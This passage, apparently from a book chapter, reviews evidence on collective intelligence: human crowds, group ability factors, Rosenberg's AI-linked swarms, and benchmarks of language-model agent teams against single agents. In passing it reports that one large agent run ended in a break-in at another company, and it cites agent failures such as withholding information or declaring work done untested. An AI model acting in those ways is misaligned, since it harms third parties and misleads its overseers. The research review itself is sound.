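Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The members' squared errors average 1,500, and the diversity of their guesses is 1,400. Because diversity can't be negative, the average guess can never have a larger squared error than the members have on average. Measured by squared error, it therefore always meets the average-member baseline, however little the members know. In this example it fails the best-member baseline, because one person was exactly right.

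A few wild guesses can make a group's average less accurate than a typical member's guess. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The answer was 198. The arithmetic mean of the students' first guesses was 838, because a few were enormous, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 174. Over all six questions, the arithmetic mean was more accurate than only 21% of the individual guesses. On a logarithmic scale, the average was more accurate than 77% of them.

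The experiment tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. The students worked in sessions of 12 and gave five guesses for each question, each of which was paid according to its accuracy. On some questions they saw the group's average after each round, on others they saw everybody's guesses, and on the rest they saw no information about the others' guesses. When students saw such information, their guesses converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident, and the true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses. A government consulting such a group could therefore receive advice that agreed closely but was wrong.

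The students' estimates moved closer to the middle of the group, which itself hardly moved, and became more accurate on average. This gain in accuracy follows from the identity, because if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by as much as the diversity.

Sharing reasons may help more than sharing numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let undergraduates discuss each of 16 questions online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten. Their second guesses were significantly better than their first on 12 questions, while students who guessed twice alone did not improve on any. When asked for the Earth's circumference, which is 24,901 miles, students paid for their individual accuracy cut their median error from 20,500 miles to 7,099. These figures are for individual guesses,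 which can improve just by converging, so they don't directly contradict the Zurich result about the group's average.

The effect of social influence also depends on people's initial estimates. In the Zurich experiment, the group's error fell slightly when students saw the arithmetic mean. On all six questions, the arithmetic mean was too high and the geometric mean was too low, so moving estimates towards the arithmetic mean made the geometric mean more accurate. If most students had started too high, the same influence would have increased the group's error. This may be one reason for the conflicting findings that *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes.

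### The dispute over a general factor

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have a more general ability than the narrow skill of estimating a number. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. In one of their two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together, then played checkers against a computer.

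Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. Individuals show the same pattern, which psychologists summarise with a single factor, general intelligence. That factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in people's test scores. The equivalent factor for groups, which Woolley and colleagues call c, accounted for 43%, and the next largest factor for 18%. A group's c correlated at 0.52 with its success at checkers, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the highest-scoring member. The other study, with 152 groups and an architectural design task, gave similar results, although c was a weaker predictor.

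Groups tended to have a higher c if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, if everyone spoke about equally often, and if they included more women. Groups with more women did better largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

If these findings hold, the way members interact affects a group's performance on many kinds of task, which is part of what the case for collective superintelligence requires. But Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, and a factor can predict which groups will do better even if every group does worse than its best member. In the design study, 63 people also did the task alone, but the researchers used their results to show that individual intelligence predicts success at it, not to test whether groups do better.

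Other researchers doubt that the collective intelligence factor, c, exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that c explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also identified two flaws that may have inflated the correlations between tasks. Groups that made little effort would do badly on every task, which looks like low general ability. The data also came in clusters, and scores within a cluster can be similar for reasons other than ability.

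Woolley and two co-authors published a reply in 2018. She also contributed to a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for the collective intelligence factor, c. How a group's members collaborated best predicted its c, followed by their individual skill and the group's composition.

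The pooled analysis does not settle the dispute, because much of the evidence comes from one network of researchers. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found 19 samples, only seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Her network reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all the independent attempts failed at least partly. Across the samples that allowed the test, c had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task. Earlier reviews of group research had found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance, so c may predict performance no better than average intelligence does. However, that correlation was only 0.06 in the few studies of c that also measured individual intelligence.

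Some of the failed replications are also weak evidence. *High-performing teams* studied 29 groups and found that none of Woolley's three predictors was statistically significant. The correlation for judging emotions was 0.27, almost the same as her 0.26, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. The correlations for equal speaking and the proportion of women had the opposite sign from hers.

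The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* and describe a comparison of earlier experiments in which c appeared only across well-structured tasks, those with a clear route to one correct answer. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 pooled studies and now divide c into collective memory, attention and reasoning. Groups probably differ somewhat in general ability, but it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the members' interaction and how much from their individual intelligence.

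### When a group beats its best member

Small groups can outperform their best member. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and his colleagues asked pairs of people which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When the two disagreed, they talked it over. Pairs with similar eyesight outperformed their better member.

Bahrami's team explained this with a model in which each person accurately communicates how confident they are. If the members' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, and the better member would do better alone. The pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker one is at least about 41% as sensitive. Both members must also report their confidence honestly and accurately. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which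 discussion increased errors more in overconfident pairs than in other pairs.

Groups of three to five people can pass the best-member test on code-breaking puzzles. In a 2006 experiment by Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues, ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn the solver proposed a sum in letters, learned the answer in letters and guessed part of the code. Groups of all three sizes needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. Members could suggest more informative sums to each other and catch each other's mistakes, and anyone could check whether a deduction was correct. Diversity helps in Hong and Page's theorem under the same condition, that every agent can recognise a better solution.

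Talking can also waste effort. In 1958 Donald Taylor and his colleagues found that four people who brainstormed separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four who brainstormed together. Later experiments traced much of the loss to waiting, since only one person can speak at a time. Brainstorming divides easily into independent pieces, so conversation adds an unnecessary serial part to the task.

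### Rosenberg's human swarms

A conversation among hundreds of people has the same problem on a larger scale. Louis Rosenberg has proposed two ways around it and presents the later one as a possible route to "collective superintelligence". His company, Unanimous AI, sells the method, and its staff wrote most of the studies, some with a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University.

In his artificial swarms, which date from 2015, each person uses a mouse or touchscreen to move an on-screen magnet. The magnets pull together on a shared pointer, which moves towards one of several answers. People see where it is heading and can change how they pull, much as scout bees adjust to one another's dances. Software uses these movements to estimate how strongly each person holds an opinion. In one study by the company and researchers at MIT, financial traders forecast 36% more accurately as a swarm than when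 the researchers combined the traders' survey answers.

With a pointer, a group can only choose among answers listed in advance. Rosenberg introduced a conversational version for open questions in 2023. The software divides a large group into chat rooms of about five people and puts an AI agent in each room. The agent summarises the room's discussion and passes the main points to another room's agent, which presents them there as if it were a participant. The design imitates a school of fish, in which each fish responds only to a few neighbours but information still crosses the whole school. The system is not strictly a swarm, because central software measures the support for each answer and announces the result.

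In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs. The participants chose among ten possible numbers of gumballs, both in a survey and in a four-minute conversation spread over 47 rooms. The researchers also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for an estimate.

| Method | Error in gumballs | Error as a share of the true number |
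|---|---|---|
| Average person | 361 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 279 | 42% |
| Average of the survey answers | 163 | 25% |
| Conversational swarm | 82 | 12% |

The study used a single jar, so the last three rows each record one estimate, and the swarm's lead over the survey average could easily be luck. Lorenz's identity guaranteed that the survey average would beat the average person. Rosenberg and his co-authors also did not count how many of the 241 people individually beat the swarm.

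An intelligence test provides better evidence because it has many questions. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Groups of about 35 people in seven linked rooms answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, while 35 other people working alone averaged 45.7%. On the harder half of the test, the groups got 70.1% and the individuals 29.5%. The researchers gave the average individual an IQ of 100, which put the groups at 128. An earlier pointer swarm had gained 14 points on the same kind of test.

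None of the 35 individuals scored as high as the average group. This is close to a best-member test, but the individuals were not members of the groups. On the bell curve the study fits to their scores, about 3% of people would score 80.5% or more. A group of 35 would therefore contain about one such person on average, with a two-in-three chance of containing at least one. The groups did about as well as one would expect their best members to do alone, which is still impressive because nobody had to identify those members in advance.

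It is less clear how much the links between rooms contributed. The researchers simulated a crowd without conversation by taking solo answers at random, finding the most popular answer in each of six small groups, and then finding the most popular answer among the groups. This simulated crowd scored 64.1%. Voting in two stages discards information, so a single vote by everybody might have scored higher. The comparison also removes both the conversation within rooms and the links between them. Five people can solve many of these puzzles by talking, since whoever sees the pattern can explain it. A fairer control would have used the same rooms without the AI messengers.

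The football study did compare a swarm with its own members. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, asked groups of 25 to 30 fans to choose five players within a fixed budget each week for 11 weeks. Everyone first made their own selection. The swarm averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual and 74.2 for a team made of the most popular choices. It beat 66% of the individual selections, so about a third of them did better. Some of those individuals were lucky that week, and a fairer test would have followed each person through the season, but the result does not show that the swarm was better than its best members.

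In the company's most recent study, the AI agents supplied information instead of carrying it between rooms. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 games. In half the trials, an agent followed the conversation and searched the internet for facts the group was missing. The agents raised the share of correctly predicted winners from 60.0% to 76.4%, but made no significant difference to forecasts of total runs. The study did not test the agent alone, so the improvement may have come more from the search than from the group.

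None of these studies varied the size of the swarm on the same task. Rosenberg argues that the method could link thousands or millions of people and that this might produce superintelligence, but an experiment with 35 people does not show how much a thousand more would add.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played White against more than 50,000 people, who had about a day to vote online for each of their moves. Microsoft, which hosted the game, recruited four young players to recommend moves, and participants used a forum to share their own analysis, some of it from chess programs. One of the four, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined the best of this analysis with her own, and voters followed her recommendations for most of the game.

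Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said that he had never put as much effort into a game. The World played far better than its typical member could have, and probably better than Krush would have alone. It still lost to one person, although its members together spent vastly more hours on the game. One game is weak evidence, especially since Kasparov had the small advantage of playing White. But the World's strength clearly depended on the forum and the advisers as well as on numbers, because 50,000 amateurs voting without that help would have had no way to find moves that most of them couldn't see.

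### Which baselines human groups pass

| Task | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging guesses | Passes on average error | Usually fails |
| Spotting a faint target in pairs | Passes if confidence is accurate | Passes if abilities are similar and confidence is accurate |
| Breaking a code | Passes | Passes with three to five members |
| Pattern puzzles in linked chat rooms | Passes | Roughly equal |
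| Choosing a fantasy football team | Passes | Fails |
| Chess with advisers and a forum | Passes | Probably passes |

Few experiments have compared a group with one person who had the same total time. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler came close in 2008 by asking people the same factual questions twice. Averaging a person's two guesses helped about a tenth as much as averaging in somebody else's guess, or about a third as much when the person's guesses were three weeks apart. A person's second guess tends to repeat the errors of the first, so for this task two people are better than one person with twice the time. Conversation, by contrast, was a disadvantage in the brainstorming experiments, where four people working apart produced more than four others working together.

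Laboratory groups provide little evidence about the best human performance across many domains, because their members are mostly students or paid volunteers who have just met. Established organisations provide stronger evidence. In 2012 two collaborations of about 3,000 physicists each announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a discovery no physicist could have made alone. Those collaborations had years of training, specialised roles and managers, but they worked in one field. Bostrom would also count them among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence has to surpass.

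## Controlled experiments with groups of artificial agents

Experimenters can copy an artificial agent exactly, control what it sees and count every step of its work. They can therefore compare a group with a single agent that has the same total resources, which biologists can rarely do with animals. The agents in these experiments range from simple ones defined by a few numbers and a formula to language-model agents that can write software.

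### Search by ants and particles

Ant colony optimisation, which Marco Dorigo developed in the early 1990s, turns the ants' pheromone trail into a search method. Its standard test is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The ants exist only in a computer program. At each city, an ant chooses the next one from those it has not yet visited, with a probability proportional to

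τ^α × (1/d)^β

Here τ is the pheromone on the connection, d is its length, and α and β set how much each of them matters. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every connection:

new τ = (1 − ρ) × old τ + deposits

A fraction ρ of the pheromone on each connection evaporates. Each ant that used the connection deposits Q/L, where Q is a constant and L is the length of the ant's whole tour, so shorter tours leave more pheromone.

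Suppose there are four cities, A, B, C and D. The distances are 2 for A–B and C–D, 3 for B–C and D–A, and 4 for the diagonals A–C and B–D. The shortest tour, ABCD, has length 10. Let α and β be 1, ρ be 0.5 and Q be 10, and let every connection start with one unit of pheromone. In the first round, one ant happens to take ABCD and deposits 1 unit on each of its connections. Another takes ABDC, which has length 12, and deposits 0.83 on each of its connections. In the second round, both ants take ABCD.

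| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheromone on A–B and C–D | 1 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| Pheromone on B–C and D–A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Pheromone on A–C and B–D | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Chance that the next ant finds the shortest tour | 47% | 54% | 81% |

If the first ants were unlucky, the colony could get stuck on a worse tour, as the Argentine ants did on the long branch. Evaporation gives the colony a chance to recover but does not guarantee recovery.

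Particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, searches for the best value of one or more numbers. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v. It remembers the best position it has found, p, and knows the best that any particle has found, g. At each step it moves as follows:

new v = wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

new x = x + new v

The constant w sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the best position is 4 and positions score better the closer they are to it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let w, c₁r₁ and c₂r₂ always equal 0.5. One particle starts at rest at 0 and the other at rest at 10. The first is closer to 4, so it stays at 0 while the second moves to 5, which becomes the new best position found. On the second step,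 both particles move to 2.5. On the third, the first particle moves to 5 and the second to 3.75, which is closer to 4 than any earlier position.

Engineers use these methods to route vehicles, schedule factories and tune designs, especially when they can score a solution but have no formula for improving it. The methods are narrow because people supply most of what makes them work, expressing each problem as a set of connections or a list of numbers and writing a function that scores every candidate. The pheromone built up for one set of cities is useless for another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method of this general kind beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible scoring functions, so a swarm method can do well only on problems that suit it. Specialised programs usually do better than swarm methods on the travelling salesman problem,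 and one of them, Concorde, has found the shortest tour of 85,900 points.

Designers could instead let the agents learn their own rules by trial and error. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this becomes difficult in large groups. Ten agents with five possible actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by five. If each agent learns separately, it has to adapt to others that are also changing. One remedy is to have all the agents share one set of learned rules, but the usual tests in 2022 still involved no more than about ten agents.

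### Language models under a swarm's constraints

Agents run by a language model already have general knowledge, so nobody has to write rules for each task. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents can coordinate using only local information. Its test, SwarmBench, puts agents on a grid where each sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and can send messages of up to 120 characters to agents within view. The tasks are to surround a moving target, switch lights on and off in unison, carry food to a nest, form a shape, and push a heavy block out of an exit.

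None of the 13 models was best at every task, and only two ever scored on the hardest version of the block task, which required at least five agents to push in the same direction. Agents crowded into traffic jams, formed clusters that shared nothing with the rest of the group, or forgot where the nest was once it dropped out of their five most recent observations. The effect of group size depended on the task. Sixteen agents moved a simpler block better than eight, and groups of 12 were best at surrounding the target. But larger groups collected less food, probably because the agents got in each other's way. Messages strongly influenced what the receiving agent did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success.

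These results compare models with one another, not with a lone agent or with simple programmed rules, and all 13 models are now old. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included a single-agent comparison. It divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. Some problems, such as finding the largest number, need only one agent to collect the others' partial results, while others, such as sorting a list, may need every agent to hear from every other.

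The best of the three models had an average success rate of 36.9%. With another model, groups of two had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than a single agent with all the data, and groups of 50 had a rate at least 80% lower on the two harder levels. The amount of data grew with the group, so larger groups also had larger problems. But the agents often had the information they needed and failed to combine it. On the easiest tasks, the best model scored 88% with credit for partly correct work, but its success rate was 62%.

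Agents need no intelligence to find the largest of a hundred scattered numbers. If each agent keeps passing on the largest number it has heard, they will all end up with the right one. The language-model agents had to invent such a procedure and then follow it without mistakes, since a single mistake can spoil the result. Simple agents with well-chosen rules are therefore better at such tasks than clever agents that improvise.

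Thinking alike makes a group's votes less informative, but it gives copies of one model an advantage when they must predict each other. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide goals among themselves. After exchanging their initial rankings of the goals, copies of the same model could usually settle a conflict by deciding separately, without further messages.

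### Work that splits and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of team structures, tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, and gave every system the same tools and instructions. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. Decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct messages between members.

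| Task | Single agent | Best team | Structure of best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

On financial analysis, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. One agent could study regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On the planning task, independent teams did 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the first two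 jobs took almost no work and only the crafting changed anything. Across all tasks and team structures, using a team reduced performance by an average of 0.3%.

Teams help less when a single agent already does well, which is the most reliable pattern in the data. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. The office tasks are a mild exception. Newer models succeed alone at many more tasks, so if the pattern holds for them, the problems on which teams help will keep getting harder.

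Mistakes also spread differently under each structure:

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how far failures spread and create extra work. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since they failed at 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for the single agent. Error amplification no longer predicted performance significantly once the researchers took other measures into account. The ordering still makes sense, because a coordinator can catch an error before it reaches the final answer, and independent teams have nothing that can do this. Hybrid teams had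 the most misunderstandings and conflicting assignments, which accounted for 12.4% of their errors by the researchers' count, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

Teams and single agents were only roughly matched on resources. They had the same limit on total steps, but the teams took more turns, so part of the gain on financial analysis may have come from doing more work. The teams were also small, with at most nine agents, and one of the weaker models peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar optimum for groups building web applications, where the number of tokens (words or parts of words) each agent used was lowest at about eight agents and then rose. The best group size for quality could be different from the one that minimizes token use per agent.

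Kim and colleagues based their analysis of errors on a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who read records of agent teams at work and identified 14 ways the teams fail. These fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. For example, an agent may ignore its instructions, withhold something another agent needs, or declare the job finished without testing the result. The list is useful for designing better teams, but it doesn't show that teams are worse than individuals, because a single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early.

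### Teams and their best members

Teams can also do worse than their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four language-model agents classic exercises from organisational psychology, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent in each team received the experts' reasoning about the items. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted. In a similar exercise about a shipwreck, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the informed agent's, and telling the team who the expert was did not help. People usually defer to a known expert in such exercises.

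The agents compromised instead. In one conversation, the expert explained why a portable heater would be of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, and another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on two of the three exercises, and teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, because one agent with a deliberately terrible ranking barely affected the result.

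Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on standard question sets, with 100 questions from each:

| Question set | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
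| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

According to the paper's summary, teams fall up to 41.1% short of their best member. That figure compares the team with the last column, which shows the score of an imaginary judge who picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. The teams scored within two points of the member with the best overall score on four of the five sets, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. The gap was large only in mathematics. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it beat its best member on four sets, but a real team would rarely have that information.

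Discussion beat a simple vote on every set, and doubled the score on the hardest. These teams mixed strong and weak models, so in an equal vote the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. In a discussion, models with better answers could persuade the others, although this took more computation.

### Many attempts at one problem

Extra attempts help groups of AI agents as they do groups of animals. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability

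1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts, 92% with 50 and more than 99% with 100. In a 2024 experiment by Bradley Brown and colleagues, a model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each fault and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Automatic tests identified the attempts that worked.

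Extra attempts are nearly useless without some way of recognising a correct one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, choosing one of 50 at random still gives a 5% chance. A vote does no better if the model gives the same wrong answer more than 5% of the time. In Pappu and colleagues' teams, voting gave the right answer to less than a third of the Humanity's Last Exam questions that at least one member could answer.

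Even a slightly unreliable check limits the benefit of making more attempts. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Fifty attempts will produce on average 2.5 correct answers and almost as many wrong ones that pass. Choosing at random from the answers that pass gives a correct one 51% of the time, and making a thousand attempts does not improve this. The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the check must be. A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof is accurate enough, unlike an opinion on whether a business plan is sound.

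The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so this case is more realistic. Using different models can help, because one may be able to solve problems that another cannot.

A single agent could make the same attempts one after another, so the group's only advantage is speed.

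### One agent with the same budget

Debates between copies of a language model became popular in 2023, after Yilun Du and colleagues reported that debating improved answers to arithmetic and factual questions. But a debate uses many times as much computation as a single answer, and early studies often did not account for this. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, and from the second round they also read each other's messages. In one recent experiment, such a debate used about as much computation as 22 separate answers.

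Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on "thinking tokens", the units of text a model writes while working out its answer. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that director was born. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and debate, the best team design, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team design by only 0.3 points. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

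Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that other agents write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a file cannot reveal more about a crime than the file does. So an agent that uses the whole file perfectly can't do worse than one that reads only the summary. The theorem says nothing about an agent that loses track of a long file, and a good summary may then help.

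The researchers tested this by corrupting the text that the model had to read. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the text with random words, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps did better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. The single agent and the team also failed on partly different questions. In a test of 1,175 questions with one Gemini model, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent, 72 only by the team and 265 by both. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised the score from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but running both would also have cost more.

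One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder question set when the limit was 5,000 tokens. The Gemini models tended to stop reasoning well before they reached their limit, and an instruction to analyse the question more carefully raised the single agent's score to 45.5%. Part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from getting a model to use its whole budget.

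The broadest review of such comparisons is Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, which re-examines nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the team's lead disappeared when the model could also give several answers and vote. For example, in data from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a plain vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote also takes less computation than the debate because it uses only the answers from the debate's first round.

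In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than the vote or than a single agent with a matched budget. The average deficit was 4.2 percentage points across all comparisons, but only 1.2 points in those that matched a particular resource. The ninth study found a two-point advantage for teams but did not match computation question by question. Six of the nine set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so the review is not a fair sample of all research, but it does show that many published gains have a simpler explanation than cooperation.

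Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. Five copies debating for three rounds got 56.7% of exam questions right, while a vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% with about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But the debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. As in the Zurich experiment with students, communication within the group made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy.

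A simple model in the same paper shows when debate should help. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half of the agents are right at first, 55% are right after one round, but if 80% are right at first, only 76% are. Accuracy moves towards 67% from either side, because the two kinds of switch balance there. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help most where a single agent is weak. However, the model keeps the switching rates fixed, while real agents are more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them.

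Agents can gain more from exchanging messages when they start with different information. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and must say whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two who pool their numbers still know nothing about the answer, but all three together know it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a less extreme case, in which five agents chose among four candidates. The facts shared by all five favoured a wrong candidate, and each agent also had some of the private facts that favoured the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote among separate agents using nearly the same resources. But guessing would have given 25%, and one agent with all the facts got 92.5%. All five debaters mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. The debaters did slightly better, at 24.8%, when the experimenter replaced their messages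 with messages about other questions, so their advantage over the vote is poor evidence that they learned from each other.

Communication can also help if an outside check, such as a software test, rejects bad changes, or if the agents run on different models that make different mistakes. Without any of these advantages, copies of one model that read the same text gain little more from talking to each other than from the same amount of extra computation.

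### Debate inside a single model

The single agent in these comparisons may itself be using something like a debate. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examines the text that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write before they answer. Compared with ordinary models, they more often ask and answer their own questions, change perspective, disagree with an earlier step and reconcile the two views. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, summarises the work and says that this conversational structure, not simply longer thinking, causes the models' advantage on hard problems.

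The researchers tested for a causal effect by making the reasoning more conversational. In one experiment, they strengthened a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and the model's accuracy on an arithmetic game roughly doubled. In another, they rewarded models only for correct answers during training, and conversational behaviour increased. Models that had first learned from examples of dialogue improved faster.

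These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from disagreement between distinct perspectives. A model that writes "Oh! Wait" is also likely to check its work, and the checking could produce most of the gain even with only one perspective. Separating the two explanations would require testing a model that checks its work just as often without the conversational style.

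Whether such a debate counts as a collective depends on the definition. In Burgin's terms, an observer could describe the model as a compound actor with each voice as a part. But the voices share one set of learned connections and take turns adding to one text that each can read in full, so they have no private information, cannot work in parallel and need no messages to reach each other. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's classification, the whole debate would therefore be one agent thinking for longer. Evans and colleagues instead see it as a sign that intelligence is social, and expect future agents to create groups of copies for difficult problems and dissolve them afterwards. The experiment supports the idea that argument is a useful way to reason, but it did not vary the number of agents, so it provides no evidence that a million would reason better than one.

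## Reports from large groups of AI agents in operation

Most controlled experiments have used two to a hundred agents. The companies that build language models now run thousands of agents at a time on real problems, and a few of these runs are publicly known. One produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, and another ended in a break-in at a different company.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

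The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (a kind of internal friction) and f is any outside force. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, but the term (u · ∇)u, which describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, can sharpen them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this sharpening can ever overcome viscosity so that the speed of a smooth flow grows without limit in a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

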